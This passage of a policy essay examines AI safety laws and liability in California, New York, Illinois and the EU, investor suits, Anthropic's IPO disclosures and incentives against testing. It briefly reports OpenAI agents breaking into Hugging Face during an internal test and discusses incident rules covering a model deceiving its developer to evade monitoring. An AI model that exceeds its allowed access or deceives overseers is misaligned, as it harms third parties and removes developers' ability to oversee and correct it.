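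The law's redaction rules are among its better features. A company may remove material from its published documents when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit. It must also keep the unredacted information for five years. An investigator who obtained it could compare the private and public versions and establish what the company knew when it published. But the company only has to publish summaries, and it doesn't have to redact a result that it never included in one.

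#### Incidents that do not count

Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services. Lawmakers narrowed the definition of an incident before passing the bill, and losing control of a model now counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer to evade monitoring also counts, but only if it occurs outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and materially increases catastrophic risk.

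The weakness of this definition became clear when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the attack and that Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called this a mistake. NHTSA's order is stricter in this respect, because a crash that sets off an airbag must be reported even if nobody is hurt. A regulator that hears only about disasters learns slowly, because near misses are usually more common.

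In September 2026, California's governor told state agencies to develop recommendations on mandatory independent verification, auditors based inside companies and broader incident reporting, according to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026). The state has passed laws to accredit AI auditors and to register them from 2029, but neither requires laboratories to be audited.

There is less than a year of experience with these rules, too little for a before-and-after study like Kaplan and Irvin's, but they have already changed what critics can accuse a company of. When xAI departed from its safety policy in 2025, critics could accuse it only of breaking a promise. The Midas Project could later accuse OpenAI of breaking the law.

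### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It copies much of SB 53, including the definition of a critical safety incident, so it too could fail to cover an attack that injures nobody. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, describes how the two laws differ.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours after having good reason to believe it happened |
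| Who receives summaries of internal-use risk | Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, in confidence |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

New York's deadline is harder to delay, because putting off a formal conclusion about what happened doesn't postpone it. The new office can also write further reporting rules, so New York could close some gaps without passing another law. The penalties are small in both states. A $1 million penalty equals about 18 hours of revenue for a developer that only just qualifies as large, with $500 million a year. An earlier version of SB 53 would have allowed penalties of $10 million.

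Illinois passed its own law in mid-2026. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* says the law adds a yearly compliance audit of large frontier developers by an independent third party, a requirement that California's lawmakers had dropped from SB 53. An auditor could discover that a company had skipped a test it promised to run, but if the promise was vague, the auditor will have no precise standard to check against.

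### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act gives a regulator more direct access. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to send the Commission a safety framework and a report on each model, and to publish summaries where needed to assess or reduce the risks.

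Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models itself, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can use these powers to obtain internal findings that a company left out of its public summary. The public would learn of those findings only if the Commission or the company published them, so buyers have to trust that the Commission has checked for them.

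### Whether federal law has displaced the state rules

The Trump administration has tried to override state AI laws since December 2025, when an executive order created a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court. The White House proposed a national standard in March 2026. In July, the FTC sought comments on a policy statement suggesting that federal rules override state laws that conflict with them, such as Colorado's AI Act. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reported on November 29 that none of these measures is a statute. EPIC, a privacy group, argues that neither the president nor the FTC has the authority to override state laws. SB 53 remains in force for now.

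States may still retreat under pressure. Colorado replaced its AI Act in May, before any court had ruled on lawsuits by xAI and the Justice Department. EPIC said the new version removed many important safety and testing requirements.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, could affect the frontier laws more directly. It would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting, the main subjects of SB 53 and the laws modeled on it. But one of the bill's two sponsors, Lori Trahan, said in November that she wants federal law to be a minimum, so that states could keep stricter rules. Someone would then have to decide which rules are stricter. A state that requires a report within 72 hours but accepts a vague one might be stricter than the federal government on timing and weaker on detail.

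## Liability: whether the threat of paying makes claims more accurate

The fines in California's and New York's frontier AI laws are small for the companies they cover. A customer, patient or investor who sues can sometimes win far more. The branch of law they sue under determines what they have to prove about the vendor's internal findings.

### Four kinds of claim

Take the earlier example of a fall detector that caught 60% of falls in its maker's own trial but promised 90% in the brochure.

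| | Who sues | What they must prove | Whether the maker's knowledge matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer protection | A buyer, regulator or state | The brochure was likely to mislead buyers about something important | Often not |
| Product liability | Someone the product harmed | A defect or missing warning caused the harm | Not for a defect under EU law, but often for a missing warning in the US |
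| Securities law | An investor | The company made a false or misleading statement that mattered to investors | Usually, with an exception for share offerings |
| Contract | The customer | The maker broke a promise in the contract | No |

In a consumer-protection case, the maker's trial is helpful but not essential, because an independent re-test that found 60% could also show that the brochure was misleading.

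Someone who lay injured overnight after the detector missed a fall would need the trial results more, because even a detector that worked as advertised would miss one fall in ten, so a single miss proves little. The brochure would also help, because EU courts consider how a maker presents a product when deciding how much safety people may expect from it.

Investors usually have to show that the company knew its statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true, so they need to find out who saw the internal test results and when. The company is safer saying nothing, because the US Supreme Court held in *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024) that investors cannot sue over a pure omission under the main securities rule against misleading statements, though they can sue over a half-truth.

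A customer with a contract only has to show that the contract promised 90% and that the detector fell short. But the vendor usually writes the contract, and may exclude the brochure's claims or limit what it will pay. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves losses caused by an AI agent with the customer. Large buyers can insist on better terms. According to Ho and colleagues, US federal agencies must make sure their contracts let them test AI tools used in high-stakes settings, and a 2025 government memo on buying AI calls for plans with measurable outcomes. If a contract required the detector to catch 90% of falls in the buyer's own tests, the buyer could show that it fell short without seeing the maker's files.

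### Europe's rule on withheld evidence

From December 9, 2026, the EU's revised Product Liability Directive will treat software, including AI, as a product. People harmed by a product must prove that it was defective, but not that its maker was careless. Evidence of a defect is often in the maker's files.

The directive therefore lets a court order a company to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has shown that the claim is plausible. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets. If the company fails to disclose the evidence, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the product was defective, though the company can try to rebut this. The claimant still has to prove the harm and usually that the defect caused it.

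A court applying this rule treats silence as bad news. Grossman and Milgrom expected buyers to do the same, but many people in Jin and colleagues' experiment did not. The rule does not solve the problem Dye described, because a company cannot withhold a result it never had. A company may have to compile its evidence into an understandable form instead of just handing over documents, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), but it does not have to run a test it skipped.

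A second presumption may help in that situation. If technical complexity makes a defect or its effect excessively difficult to prove, the claimant only has to show that it is likely. A patient harmed by an AI diagnosis might qualify. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording, which may conflict with the directive. The European Justice Forum, a business group, has asked the European Commission to explain how courts should apply the presumptions, according to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive*.

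The directive covers injuries, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial losses. A hospital that wasted money on a poor sepsis tool could not claim compensation under it, though a patient injured by the tool could. The directive also applies only to products that companies put on the market after December 8, so AI systems already on sale by then stay under the old rules unless an update substantially changes them.

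Harm during testing is a larger omission. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were part of an internal test, not a product on sale. The Commission proposed separate liability rules for AI in 2022 but withdrew them in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new rules in October. One of them, Kim van Sparrentak, wants the rules to cover testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook.

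#### Late implementation

The directive takes effect through national laws, and many countries are late in adopting them. In late summer 2026, Reed Smith found that three of the 27 member states had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), 12 had drafted legislation, seven had taken only first steps, and five had made no known progress.

Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). The *PLD implementation tracker* had called the disclosure duties and presumptions "particularly challenging" for German law. Januschewsky (2026) reports in *Neue Produkthaftung* that Austria's public consultation on a draft ended on November 12, and that the government had still not sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline.

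The Commission can take late countries to court, but the process is slow. When governments missed deadlines for other directives in September, it sent them formal letters and gave them two months to respond, according to The Brussels Times' *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms* (2026). In the meantime, an injured person generally can't rely on a directive directly against a private company, so the same faulty product could lead to a presumption of defect in Germany but not in Austria.

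### Investors' suits over AI claims

*New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026) cites a count of 16 AI-related investor class actions filed in the United States in 2025, up 7% from 2024 and 129% from 2023. That implies about 15 filings in 2024 and seven in 2023. Counts this small are a poor measure of how many companies mislead investors, especially since anyone can file a weak case.

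An investor lawsuit against Cruise and its owner, General Motors, is one of the more informative cases. After a 2023 crash, Cruise publicly suggested that its car had stopped on impact, and the full account emerged only when California suspended its permit. In March 2025, a federal court in Michigan compared the company's statements with the regulatory record and ruled that the differences were enough for investors to pursue claims that the statements were false and that the company had known this or been reckless. The court did not decide whether either claim was true.

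The court dismissed the claim about Cruise calling its cars "fully driverless", because investors would have understood this to mean only that nobody sat behind the wheel. But it let the claim about "Level 4" autonomy go ahead, because an industry standard defines that term.

Pao and colleagues, lawyers at a firm that advises companies, conclude that plain, nontechnical language is safer because a court is less likely to measure it against a definition. They also advise companies to document the factual basis for each AI claim before making it. A company that followed only the first piece of advice would reduce its legal risk by making its claims vaguer, without making them more accurate.

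New state laws may make it easier to prove what executives knew. Connecticut, like California, now requires large frontier developers to give their officers and directors quarterly summaries of employees' reports about catastrophic risk. If a chief executive later assured investors that such risks were small, the investors' lawyers could ask for the summaries.

### Anthropic's threshold as a claim to investors

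Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it first sold shares to the public in November 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in such an offering can sue if the registration statement was materially false or misleading, without proving that the company knew. The threat of a lawsuit matters because the SEC does not vouch for the statement's contents. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus".

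*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of what Anthropic told investors about AI speeding up its research. On October 26, the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On November 2, it added that this had already happened. On November 10, it said it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI doubling the pace of progress. It based that conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. It also removed a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

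In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. Fear of lawsuits may have encouraged the later admission, but the timing does not show that it did. METR published its own assessment on November 5, between the second and third versions.

In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, Anthropic says it does not consider the model to have met the threshold. Zinner points out that both documents can be right, because the card is about one model and the filing about where the company's research is heading.

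An expectation is harder to prove false than a measurement. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that even a sincere opinion in a registration statement can be misleading if it omits important facts about its basis. Anyone who challenged Anthropic's statement would therefore want to see its forecasts, some of which the company had redacted from METR's assessment. In the filing, Anthropic does not say which future models it means or how much acceleration it expects. US law gives companies some protection for forecasts that turn out wrong, but not in an initial public offering.

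The statement is also unusual because it could mislead in either direction. Understating the acceleration would hide a danger, and overstating it could inflate the share price. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes AI that improves AI as the company's core business plan.

For most risks, a company is much more likely to be sued for omitting the risk than for exaggerating it, so it has reason to list everything. Anthropic devoted 90 pages of its first filing to risk and said its products could pose an "existential risk to humanity", according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). Mowshowitz still thought the filing considerably downplayed the danger. A long list can protect a company in court even if readers can't tell from it which risks worry the company's staff most.

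### A suit based on the companies' own warnings

On November 12, the nonprofit Public Citizen and three other groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in San Francisco. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* seeks a court order against the companies, not damages. It relies on a California law that prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices.

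In its own suit, California accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safety. The nonprofits, by contrast, mostly treat the companies' warnings as true, writing in their complaint, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong." They cite Amodei's statement that there is about a 25% chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" and Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover an AI catastrophe.

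The nonprofits allege that the companies know they have no reliable way to control their systems. If the court accepts that developing such systems is unfair or unlawful, the nonprofits may not need to show that the companies' statements differed from their findings.

The groups must first show that they are entitled to sue. This law requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property because of the practice they challenge. California's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organization can meet this requirement by diverting resources to counter the practice, which may help the groups. The companies have 30 days after receiving the complaint to file a formal answer, so their answers were not yet due in early December.

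A victory for the nonprofits could make companies less willing to discuss danger. The nonprofits took much of their evidence from interviews, blog posts and a securities filing, and a company that had never mentioned catastrophic risk would have given them less to quote. But securities law pushes companies to disclose risks, at least if they sell shares to the public.

### Whether liability changes what companies say

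A false claim is profitable if the company gains more from it than it expects to lose in court. *Demand for "Healthy" Products* (Rao and Wang, 2017) examined sales of four food products after the FTC made the manufacturers drop false health claims. Monthly revenue fell by 12% to 67%.

Suppose an AI product earns $100 million a year, $12 million of which depends on a false claim. If that $12 million is all profit and the company has a one-in-three chance of being caught, as Dyck, Morse and Zingales estimated for corporate frauds, the penalty has to exceed $36 million to make the claim unprofitable.

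Many penalties are trivial relative to large developers' revenue. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That is about $185 million a day. The table compares several possible costs with this daily revenue. The 10% loss in the last row is hypothetical.

| Possible cost | Amount | Equivalent revenue |
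|---|---|---|
| Maximum penalty under California's SB 53 | $1 million | 8 minutes |
| Maximum for a repeat violation in New York | $3 million | 23 minutes |
| EU AI Act fine of 3% of annual revenue | About $2 billion | 11 days |
| Investors' losses if a false statement made the offering's shares worth 10% less than they paid | $8.1 billion | 44 days |

Anthropic could therefore owe its investors far more than it could owe under California's frontier AI law. But investors can recover only if the shares lose value, so securities law does little about a false safety claim that never affects the price. If the $25 billion judgment against Meta survives an appeal, it will show that consumer-protection penalties can be even larger.

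Large awards do not guarantee more accurate claims. Three months after a Florida jury ordered Tesla to pay $243 million over an Autopilot crash, Elon Musk was still promoting crash statistics that compared different types of crash. But the verdict did not depend on those statistics, so it gave Tesla only a weak reason to correct them.

Two studies of financial disclosure link shareholder lawsuits to less disclosure. *Shareholder Litigation and Changes in Disclosure Behavior* (Rogers and Van Buskirk, 2009) examined companies involved in 827 investor class actions over their disclosures. It found evidence that the companies disclosed less after being sued, and no sign that the information they disclosed got better. *Shareholder Litigation and Corporate Disclosure* (Bourveau, Lou and Wang, 2018) examined state laws that made one kind of shareholder suit harder to bring, and found that companies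 then disclosed more.

But Houston, Lin and colleagues (2019) found the reverse in *Litigation Risk and Voluntary Disclosure*, which used other legal changes. Companies issued fewer earnings forecasts when the risk of a suit fell and more when it rose. The effect may depend on the kind of suit, since companies have a reason to speak if they fear being sued for hiding bad news, but a reason not to forecast if they fear being sued over a wrong forecast.

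All three studies measured how much companies told investors, mainly about their finances. They do not show whether liability makes claims about products more accurate. An AI vendor that stopped publishing error rates would have fewer false claims to defend, but its customers would know less.

### The reward for not testing

Liability can also discourage a vendor from finding out whether its product works. Suppose that a product has a 20% chance of a hidden fault that would cause $50 million of harm. A reliable test costs $1 million, and fixing the fault costs $10 million. A vendor that tests, and fixes any fault it finds, spends an average of

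$1 million + 0.2 × $10 million = $3 million

and prevents an average of $10 million of harm. The test is clearly worthwhile for society, but whether the vendor runs it depends on the law.

| When the vendor has to pay | Average cost without testing | Average cost with testing | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only if it knew about the fault | $0 | $3 million | Don't test |
| Whenever the fault causes harm | $10 million | $3 million | Test |
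| Whenever the fault causes harm, but victims of an untested product can prove it only one time in five | $2 million | $3 million | Don't test |

Removing the need to prove that the vendor knew about a fault is therefore not enough if victims also struggle to prove the fault itself. In this example, the vendor has a reason to test once victims can win more than 30% of the time. The EU's presumption for technically complex cases could raise victims' chances of winning even when the vendor has no test results to disclose.

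The directive also leaves companies less to gain from not knowing about a defect. Most countries let a maker escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. That defense depends on what was discoverable, not on what the maker knew, so it wouldn't help a company that skipped an ordinary test which would have revealed the defect.

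A company might also run tests but avoid writing down the results. Reed Smith warns that in many EU countries, messages to and from in-house lawyers are not protected from disclosure, so staff may prefer to discuss a bad result by phone. But engineers need written results to improve a product, and a laboratory with thousands of employees can't run its tests by word of mouth. US courts can also punish a company for destroying records once it expects a lawsuit.

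No one knows how often fear of lawsuits stops AI companies from testing. Norden advised IBM against a rigorous study of Watson, which shows that the incentive to avoid testing can be real, but he may have been worried about lost sales rather than lawsuits.

#### Duties to test and safe harbors

A duty to test increases the financial risk vendors face if they don't know about their products' flaws. The FTC's rule on advertising evidence already works this way. Under the EU directive, courts must also presume a defect if a product failed to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the harm that occurred. If the law required a safety test and the vendor skipped it, the missing result could count against the vendor.

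A safe harbor instead reduces the penalty for companies that find, report and fix their own problems. The US Environmental Protection Agency has offered this to polluters for decades. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) compared the violations that companies reported under the policy with those that the agency found itself, and concluded that the typical self-reported violation was relatively minor. However, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that companies that reported themselves and committed to self-policing went on to improve their compliance and environmental performance.

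An AI safe harbor could have the same weakness: vendors might report small errors to earn goodwill and stay silent about large ones. It would work better if it excluded any result that the vendor had already contradicted in public. Otherwise, a company could advertise a false figure for years and then reduce its liability by disclosing the true one.

Whether the law reduces penalties or keeps evidence out of court also matters. Since 2005, US hospitals have been able to send analyses of medical errors to patient safety organizations, and federal law generally keeps those analyses out of lawsuits. A similar privilege might persuade AI vendors to test more and record more of what they find, but an injured patient could then struggle to prove what the vendor knew. Lower fines for prompt disclosure would leave the test results available in court.
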